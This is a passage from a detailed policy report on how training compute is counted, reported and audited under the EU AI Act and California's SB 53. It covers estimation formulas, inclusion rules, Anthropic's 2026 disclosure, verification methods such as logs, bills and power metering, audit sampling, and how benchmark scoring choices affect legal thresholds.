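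The two methods are often not independent. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second and the operations each token should need. When they do, the second formula gives the same result as the first, so one cannot be used to check the other.

### Honest totals on both sides of the line

The table shows these choices applied to the two examples. The chip figures fit a training run about the same size as the model in the first example.

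| Choice | Total, FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, first stage of training only | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, with attention at Llama's proportion | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Simple formula, with 10 percent further training | 1.056 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Chips at 35 percent utilisation | 9.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Chips at 40 percent utilisation | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Chips at 50 percent utilisation | 1.30 × 10^26 | Yes |

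The last row uses the figure that the European Commission assumes in its worked examples of estimating a model's compute from published chip hours.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods of estimating training compute on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both results and that regulators use an average. Their main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the two results differ. This looks like a slip, but it could decide whether a model crosses a threshold of 10^26. If one method gives 8.5 × 10^25 and the other 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^25.

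The European Commission lets developers rely on a single estimate, made by any method, provided that in their best judgement it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is within this margin even if the real total is about 1.24 × 10^25, well over the European threshold of 10^25. A model that took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train could be reported at exactly 10^25, which would not meet the threshold because the total must be "greater than" 10^25.

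The margin exists because developers have to estimate before training is complete, and it is hard to read as permission to round down. Under the guidelines, the estimate should be the developer's best judgement, so a developer that knows its total is 1.2 × 10^25 should say so. Developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. When they notify the Commission, they give the total to two significant figures and describe how they got it. But a developer whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission and is only expected to keep monitoring its compute use during and after training.

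The guidelines set out how the Commission will interpret the act when enforcing it, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. California's statute has no equivalent guidelines. It sets a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and briefly lists what to include, but gives no formula or error margin.

### What goes into the total

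California counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to good scores.

The preamble to the EU's law includes all activities meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining (the long first stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule that counts a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on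 that model's current state.

| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data are public | No, if other models could reuse the data | No explicit rule |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | No | No | No explicit rule |
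| Training a separate model that scores answers | No | Usually no | No explicit rule |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | No | No | No explicit rule |

Even the items that everyone counts are open to dispute. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts and then learns from them, and producing the attempts can take far more compute than the learning. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the games depended on the program's state at that moment. California's law includes reinforcement learning but leaves open whether the attempts count.

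Synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model, raises the same problem. In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best 10, and must count the compute for all 100. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter because it requires only a forward pass, while training on a token takes 6. If the samples are equally long and the developer uses the same model for both steps, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 takes 60. A developer that left out the generation would report less than a quarter of the compute used in this stage.

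The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, excluding it from the count because it may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer could apparently lower its count by publishing a dataset it had generated. That would also give the data to competitors, so it is probably attractive only very near the threshold.

Distillation can save even more compute. A small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", and performs better than it would after ordinary training with the same compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities using about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Under the European guidelines, the student's total does not include the compute used to train the teacher. A reasonable argument for this rule is that one teacher can train many students, so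 adding its full compute to each student's total would count the same compute many times. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to divide a teacher's compute according to how much each student gained.

Whether to count failed runs depends on what the metric is for. A developer may use a lot of compute on experiments before it settles on the recipe for its final run. The Commission excludes experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them. That makes sense for measuring what went into one model, but it leaves out much of what matters if the aim is to limit how fast a company advances. Westover and Sheffield (2026) pursue that aim in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, and want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it. They accept that it will catch some harmless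 work because they consider that better than missing work that speeds up progress.

Developers can also build a model by combining other models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. They would count only the largest single figure, 10^25 FLOP, though they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The European Commission counts the compute used to train all the combined parts, which gives 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much.

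### When another company modifies the model

In the European count, a model's total keeps growing if the original developer keeps training it. The European Commission treats everything the developer does after the main pretraining run starts, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that began at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and received four relatively small updates of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each would cross 10^25 FLOP with the fourth.

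A different company that modifies the model starts its own compute count from zero. It takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model has a systemic-risk model of its own and must notify the Commission.

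The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's compute. The rule seems to allow a chain of smaller changes. Three companies in a row could each add 30 percent to the compute of the version they received without exceeding the limit, and the total would reach 2.2 times the original compute.

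California defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. A business that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model therefore appears to fall outside the definition.

### Three objections to counting compute

In an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI raises three objections to using compute as a measure of capability. As a developer subject to these thresholds, Google DeepMind has an interest in the matter, but the objections rest mostly on public examples.

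One objection to counting all training operations equally is that some add far more capability than others. According to Epoch, OpenAI's o1 was probably its earlier model GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning. That training probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, so it would have added little to the total. With this training and more computing time per answer, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent. The score on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference to the scores.

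Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that reasoning training works only on a model that already has a strong foundation, which still takes a lot of pretraining. Counting everything by default also raises the total as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. This helps when the new training uses a lot of compute, but not when a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP gains a great deal from 10 percent more, because its total stays far below 10^26.

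Epoch also objects that the usual sum of pretraining and post-training leaves out some of the compute developers use. Besides distillation, it mentions synthetic data and the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, and another company's model, GPT-4o, generated the data. President Biden's executive order did not count synthetic data generation.

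The study for the Joint Research Centre favors leaving reusable synthetic data out of the count because an auditor can't easily tell which text a model wrote, or which model wrote it. It acknowledges that the preamble of the EU's law suggests including such data. It also warns that any definition creates an incentive to design training methods that satisfy its wording but evade its purpose.

Finally, what a model can do in use also depends on what is added after training. Claude Code, for instance, makes Anthropic's Claude models much better at coding by giving them access to programming tools, without further training. Training compute does not reflect this improvement, whichever counting rules developers follow. Thresholds can still be defended as a first filter. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as the European study, argues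 that thresholds should pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that testing should then determine what precautions they need. Erben and colleagues likewise want a filter that finds the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that compute is more practical than other measures because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it without learning how the model works.

The two sides hold similar views, and two of the study's four authors, Alexander Erben and Jaime Sevilla, gave feedback on the essay. Epoch AI agrees that compute is useful for deciding which models deserve attention, and expects the most capable ones to keep coming from the largest budgets. The compute filter would fail if the most capable models were no longer those trained with the most compute. In 2025, the study's authors thought that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency, though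 they were unsure of the measurements.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave evidence that efficiency had become the stronger force, at least in its own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken considerably less. Kaplan added that outside estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability.

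Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure on social media. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish said that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points to McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. That rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had left those stages out.

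Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN shows how far off an outsider's estimate can be. Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov revised those assumptions to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The first formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP with the old assumptions and 7.3 × 10^25 with the new ones. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, yet the first estimate is about four times the second. Nesov also thinks Anthropic probably trained in 16-bit arithmetic rather than the faster 8-bit format, which would lower an estimate based on chips.

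Whether a model is "under 10^26" depends on the rules for counting compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, the figures cover the compute used in single training runs. A legal total may be higher if a developer has to add up successive updates to the same model or count private synthetic data. This probably makes no difference for models that took far less than 10^26, but it could for one at 9 × 10^25.

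### One large model or many smaller ones

The disclosure's legal effect depends on whether a statute attaches duties to companies or to individual models. For example, a large developer might have one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and four trained with 6 × 10^25 each.

In California, the large model makes the company a frontier developer, so it must write a safety framework even if customers mostly use the other four. But some duties apply to particular models. The company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and the four smaller ones are not frontier models, so they would seem to require no report however capable they are. According to IT之家, McCandlish described a broadly similar gap, saying that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

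If the company had never trained the largest model, none of this would apply to it. Anthropic is probably not in that position, since "most" suggests that at least one of its 2026 models exceeded the line, and Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier in the future without any run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. A new company that did so could build some of the world's most capable models and never become a frontier developer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

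The EU's law applies to each model separately, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. All five models in the example exceed it, so the developer would have to notify the Commission of each one it planned to sell in Europe. A Claude model that took "considerably less" than 10^26 operations may well exceed 10^25 too, so for now Anthropic's disclosure weakens the American thresholds much more than the European one. If efficiency keeps improving, models below 10^25 will later reach the same capabilities, and the Commission will have to find and designate them one at a time, because a developer's larger models do not bring its smaller ones under the law.

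Distillation shows how the two designs differ. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and sells only a student model distilled from it with 8 × 10^24. In California, training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer, even if it never releases the model. In Europe, the teacher's compute does not count toward the student's total, so the student falls below the threshold. The teacher comes under the law only if the company places it on the market. The European Commission says this can include internal use that is essential to providing a product, but its examples do not make clear whether using a model to train another qualifies.

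## How a reported compute count can be checked

Whichever threshold a law uses, regulators rely on the company the law binds to report its own total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's law, President Biden's executive order and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements all relied on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported total was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

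An auditor could redo the developer's arithmetic, which would catch a wrong formula or a forgotten stage of training. But the auditor could not tell whether the input figures were true, as happened to Eurostat with Greece's deficit. Checking the total requires evidence that someone else produced or that the developer could not easily alter later.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who must cooperate | What it exposes | Available now? |
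|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Chip-hours spent on each job | The developer | Research plans, code, data and customer use | Yes, but the developer controls them |
| Cloud bills | Chip-hours rented | The cloud provider | Spending and the timing of projects | Yes |
| Chip inventories | The most a company could compute | Whoever owns the data center | The size and location of clusters | Inspections yes, a full registry no |
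| Power records | Energy used | The site's owner or electricity supplier | When large jobs run | Yes, for rough estimates |
| Satellite images | Whether a large facility exists | Nobody | Very little | Yes |
| Records made by chips | Operations performed | The chip maker and the developer | Depends on the design | Only in forms the operator can alter |

### Logs, bills and inventories

Job logs are the best source for tying compute to a particular model. A cluster's scheduling software can record who started each job, what code and data it used, how many chips it ran on and for how long. An auditor can add up the chip-hours of the jobs that fed into one model, but needs the developer's help to identify those jobs and work out the chips' utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take roughly 69 million H100-hours.

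The developer writes the logs, so it could falsify them. Saved emails exposed Greece's altered interest figure, and a saved record could similarly expose changes to a log. For example, the developer could send the regulator a hash of its log every week. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is edited. The regulator could then tell whether the developer had rewritten the log since sending the hash, but not whether the entries were true when the developer made them.

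Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which have their own reasons to keep accurate records. According to Ansari, these providers already collect data on chip type, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. But a bill shows how long the chips were used, not how many operations they performed, so it can only give a range for total compute. A bill for the 30,000-chip run in the earlier example would show 72 million chip-hours, which is consistent with totals above and below 10^26 operations.

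Bills for rented chips are better for ruling out a compute count than for confirming one. A company that rented 10 million H100-hours and had no other chips cannot have reached 10^26 operations, because even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic those chips would have performed only about 7.2 × 10^25.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose audits that use a cloud provider's allocation logs and billing records to establish how much computing capacity each customer received. They rate the method as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive. They designed it to enforce American export controls, but the same records would help check a developer's reported compute against a training-compute threshold. Each provider has records only of the computing it supplied, so someone would have to add up a customer's use across providers. A developer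 that trains in its own data centers has no outside provider whose records could be audited.

A provider can also try to recognise training without looking at a customer's code. Ansari cites software that used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be false alarms if training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five in six flags are false alarms. No one had systematically tested the software on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

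An inventory of a company's chips puts an upper limit on how much computation it could have performed. This limit can show that a small company stayed below a threshold of 10^26 operations, since a thousand H100s running all year at 60 percent utilisation would perform only about 1.9 × 10^25. The limit is nearly useless for a large company, because 500,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under six days at 40 percent utilisation.

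Auditors of large companies also need an inventory, because even a perfect set of logs from one data center doesn't show whether the company has another. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditors' job into two parts: confirming that the compute they can see went where the company claims, and confirming that the company has no compute they can't see.

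Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but expensive and invasive. Inspectors would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with a list. A reliable list is hard to get. American export filings record what a company has received over the years, which may differ from what it has now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Physical checks can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme that included deceiving inspectors about the equipment on site. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the machines work and check the identity of the company's representatives.

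Outsiders can make their own estimates without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of the compute used by five leading developers to its existing trackers of chip sales and chip owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the compute a developer uses can differ from what it owns, because some developers mostly rent. These estimates cover whole companies, so a regulator could not use them to tell whether one model took 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26, but they might show that a company's declared totals are implausibly small for the number of chips it has.

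### Power meters and satellites

Every operation uses energy, but a power meter reading can't be converted directly into a count of operations, even if the developer can't edit the reading. The meter records only total energy, and the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power record could fail to rule out. The result is a share of the most the machine could have computed in its declared number format. In the worst case the share was 1.16, meaning the power record could not rule out hidden work 16% greater than that maximum. The share can exceed 1 because chips compute faster in some formats than in others. It fell to 0.059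 under the tightest restrictions considered, with the inspector able to rerun the declared work.

Even an unexplained share of 0.059 can be large compared with a legal threshold. At full speed, the 30,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform 2.59 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the A100 result held for that cluster, about 1.5 × 10^25 operations would be unexplained, which is more than the European threshold. The meter would also count the repeated calculations that the European guidelines let developers leave out.

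Power records seem more useful for detecting training than for measuring how much took place. During a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so a site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers looked for that rhythm in simulated data. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, provided the operator did not try to hide the training.

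They then tested eight ways of hiding a run, and only one worked against short recordings. With a full day of recording, they still caught at least 87 percent of the runs hidden that way. In small-scale training, this disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. In April, Ansari found no published false alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so these results are progress. But the data were simulated, and the researchers tested only whether they could tell training from serving a model to users, not from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

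This kind of detector would help most if a developer claimed not to be training at all. It would do little to catch a developer that trains openly but reports 9 × 10^25 operations when the true total is 1.1 × 10^26.

Infrared satellite images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data center, so they can help find sites missing from an inventory, but they can't be used to count the chips' operations or tell what the chips are calculating. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, suggests that if countries agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to close their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check. It is much easier to see that a data center has shut down than to find a 10 percent error in the reported compute total for one that is running.

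### Records made by the hardware

A reliable count kept by the chip itself would be the most direct evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. But engineers designed them for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's built-in software (firmware), so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a dishonest operator. A separate meter inside a tamper-proof enclosure would be harder to falsify, but researchers whom Ansari cites expect leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to get enough of it into use.

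Another idea is for the developer to keep records that let a verifier repeat parts of the training. The developer periodically saves a copy of the model's parameters and records which data it used next. The verifier chooses a stretch of the run, starts from the saved copy, repeats the training on the recorded data and checks that the result agrees with the next copy. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10^24 operations. The verifier would need access to the model and its training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so one proposal is to do the check on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

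This could show that the declared training happened, but not that the developer declared everything. Omission is the main worry when a law sets a threshold.

Some chips can also produce signed statements about the software they are running. In April 2026, Ansari found that these features did not yet support jobs spread across several chips, while frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands.

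Several projects address parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's network traffic outside the chips, so that the operator and the inspector don't need a processor they both trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used 23.4 hours of recordings from an external sensor on a chip's power supply to test whether the chip was doing its declared work. The check requires an honest recording for comparison. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular response. These proofs cover the use of a finished model, so they don't show how much compute was used to train it.

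A limit on training operations may be especially hard to verify. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares it with a rule that chips may only run approved models and may not train at all. Lui calls checking that training stays below a set number of FLOP "arguably more technically demanding", though the limit would let some training continue.

Much of this research is aimed at treaties between governments that distrust one another, where an inspector may have no power to compel an answer. A domestic regulator can have an easier job if the law lets it demand records, question employees and punish lies. Ansari argues that hardware meant to control commercial companies does not have to be impossible to defeat, as long as evasion costs more than compliance. For the European and American laws, comparing logs with bills and inventories will probably be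 more useful for checking compute counts in the next few years than new chips.

### Dean and Larsen's procedure

The AI Futures Project, a group that wants companies to slow the development of frontier AI, has published a detailed plan for auditing a company's compute records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the following steps:

1. The company logs every job. For research, the log includes the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and links to any AI agents involved. For customer use, it includes the account, the model, the number of tokens and, unless the customer has an agreement that forbids keeping it, the transcript.
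2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.
3. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Work that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer. The company estimates how much of its compute was idle.
4. The company publishes the resulting allocation, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
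5. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their illustration, 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to customers and 4 percent to other research. They would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California already requires, and later move them somewhere with heavier penalties for misreporting, such as the company's financial disclosures.

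The sorting in the third step is probably the hardest part. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. An earlier post, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, explains that a company knows far more about its research than a regulator does, and that most projects will probably mix safety with capabilities. It suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company would then gain little by disguising valuable capabilities work as safety research, because its competitors could read it.

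Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have a strong reason to misreport. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, even if companies try hard to get around it. This estimate assumes that companies and auditors adopt the additional measures, and it is not based on a trial. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

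Their scheme also shows how a company divides all its compute over a period, while a legal threshold concerns the operations that went into one model. Epoch AI has found that final training runs account for a small fraction of the compute companies use for research and development. Its median estimate of that share for the developer MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo models, was 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. A regulator could therefore know exactly how much compute a company used for research and development and still not know whether any model had passed 10^26 operations.

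An error that is small relative to a company's total compute can also be large relative to the compute used for one model. Half a million H100s running for a year at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 6.3 × 10^27 operations. If the 6 percent error applied to that whole total, it would be 3.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the American threshold. The underlying logs would be much more useful than the published percentages for checking one model, because an auditor could use them to trace the code and data from job to job to the finished model.

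### What a random sample can catch

Suppose 5 percent of the compute in a log is in the wrong category, and an auditor draws jobs at random in proportion to the compute they used. Each draw has a 5 percent chance of landing on a misclassified job. The chance that n draws all miss is 0.95^n, so the chance of catching at least one misclassified job is 1 − 0.95^n, or about 79 percent for 30 draws.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every misclassified job they draw. If they recognise only half, each draw has a 2.5 percent chance of finding one, and the number of draws needed for the same confidence roughly doubles.

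| Share of compute misclassified | Share of such jobs the auditor recognises | Draws | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 30 | 79% |
| 5% | All | 59 | 95% |
| 5% | Half | 59 | 78% |
| 5% | Half | 119 | 95% |
| 1% | All | 59 | 45% |

Sampling jobs in proportion to their compute makes a large misclassified run much more likely to be found. If a log lists 10,000 jobs and a single misclassified training run used 5 percent of the compute, 30 draws made this way would select that run about 79 percent of the time. If every job had the same chance of selection, 30 draws would select it about 0.3 percent of the time.

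An auditor who draws 30 jobs and finds none misclassified can be 95 percent confident only that the misclassified share is below about 9.5 percent, even if the auditor can recognise every misclassified job. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 299 draws with none misclassified. Repeating the check every two weeks helps if the company keeps misclassifying work. If the misclassified share stays at 5 percent, two rounds of 30 draws would catch at least one such job about 95 percent of the time. Repetition helps much less if the auditor fails to recognise the same kind of job every time.

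Dean and Larsen's sample of 30 comes only from projects that the company has labelled as non-capabilities work, so it is more likely to catch mislabelled work than the table suggests. In their illustration, that category is 4 percent of the company's compute. If the company wrongly added capabilities work equal to another 5 percent of its compute, more than half of the category would be mislabelled, and 30 draws would almost certainly include some of that work. But the sample would miss capabilities work that the company had labelled as serving customers.

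An auditor can't find a job that the company left out of the log by sampling the log, so the auditor also has to compare the log's total with the bills and the inventory. If the log shows 72 million H100-hours and the cloud providers billed for 80 million, 8 million hours are missing from the log. At 40 percent utilisation, those hours could account for 1.15 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the European threshold. The missing hours could also be idle time and crashed jobs, but the company would have to produce records to show that.

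## Benchmark scores as legal evidence

Even an exact, audited compute total doesn't establish what a model can do. A benchmark score is more direct evidence of capability, which is the formal criterion in the EU's law. But the same model can get very different scores depending on how someone tests it, and the developer usually runs the tests.

### Where scores have legal effect

Under EU law, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat this as a moving standard, so a score that puts a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary next year.

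The Commission can name benchmarks in secondary legislation. Until it does, only the compute rules can trigger a developer's duty to notify, whatever its model scores on benchmarks. That legislation did not look close in early 2026. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the compute threshold either.

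Scores can still decide a case. A developer arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities benefits from a low score, and the guidelines direct it to include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The developer has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the information was misleading, it can change its decision.

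Scores also count when the European Commission designates a model on its own initiative, but the criteria in the law's Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, don't name a benchmark, score or weighting. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so officials also have a good deal of discretion. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining several benchmarks into one measure with a threshold. The law's Recital 111 sets a demanding standard for benchmarks used for this purpose, which should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks.

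A low score can also reduce how much testing a model needs. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the law. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. In the American states, the legal effect of scores depends on thresholds that developers set for themselves.

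### How a score is made

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, is a good example because it is public and researchers have examined it closely. Its tasks come from problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and it passes if the change it writes passes tests it isn't shown. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

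Someone first has to choose which tasks to run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because those are the ones it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 387 of the 484 scores 80.0 percent. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 77.4 percent to 80.6 percent, depending on how many of the missing 16 it solved. Epoch has a good reason for leaving those tasks out, but a developer could have an equally respectable reason for leaving out tasks that happen to lower its score.

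The tester then decides how to present each task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) followed a popular leaderboard's practice of showing models worked examples before each question. They used 5 examples for MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), 25 for ARC (grade-school questions) and 10 for HellaSwag (common sense). Using 5 examples for MMLU is a convention, and another tester could choose a different number.

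A model's score on coding tasks also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it open files and run commands. Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, even for the same model on the same tasks.

The number of attempts can matter even more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the testing practices of eight developers, mentions "pass@5" results. These count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7^5) of solving it at least once in five. The higher figure is more useful to someone worried about hackers, who can try as often as they like, and the lower one to a company deciding whether to trust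 the model with a job.

Even on SWE-bench, where grading looks mechanical, scores depend on human choices in the tests. The tests for one task load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a model that writes a good solution under another name fails.

A benchmark score depends on how hundreds of passes and failures are combined into one number. Of the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench, 850 come from the web framework Django. Django makes up 37 percent of the score if every task counts equally, but about 8 percent if every project does.

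These choices can put a model on either side of a threshold. Suppose a hacking test has 120 website tasks and 80 cryptography tasks, and legal duties begin at a score of 40 percent. On its first attempt, a model solves 60 of the website tasks and 16 of the cryptography tasks, and refuses to try 20 others. It solves another 22 on a second or third attempt.

| How the developer reports the result | Score | Reaches 40 percent? |
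|---|---|---|
| Average of the two categories' scores | 35.0% | No |
| All tasks together | 38.0% | No |
| All tasks together, leaving out refusals | 42.2% | Yes |
| All tasks together, any of three attempts | 49.0% | Yes |

A developer could defend any of these methods, and every figure in the table is accurate.

### Contamination and broken tests

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the problems with benchmarks into nine groups. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though the views are their own. They found weaknesses even in benchmarks that researchers consider the best available, including poor documentation, contamination, gaming and a failure to separate real differences from noise. Because they deliberately selected papers mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks,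 their review is better evidence of which problems can occur than of how common they are.

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its tasks come from public code that developers commonly use to train their models.

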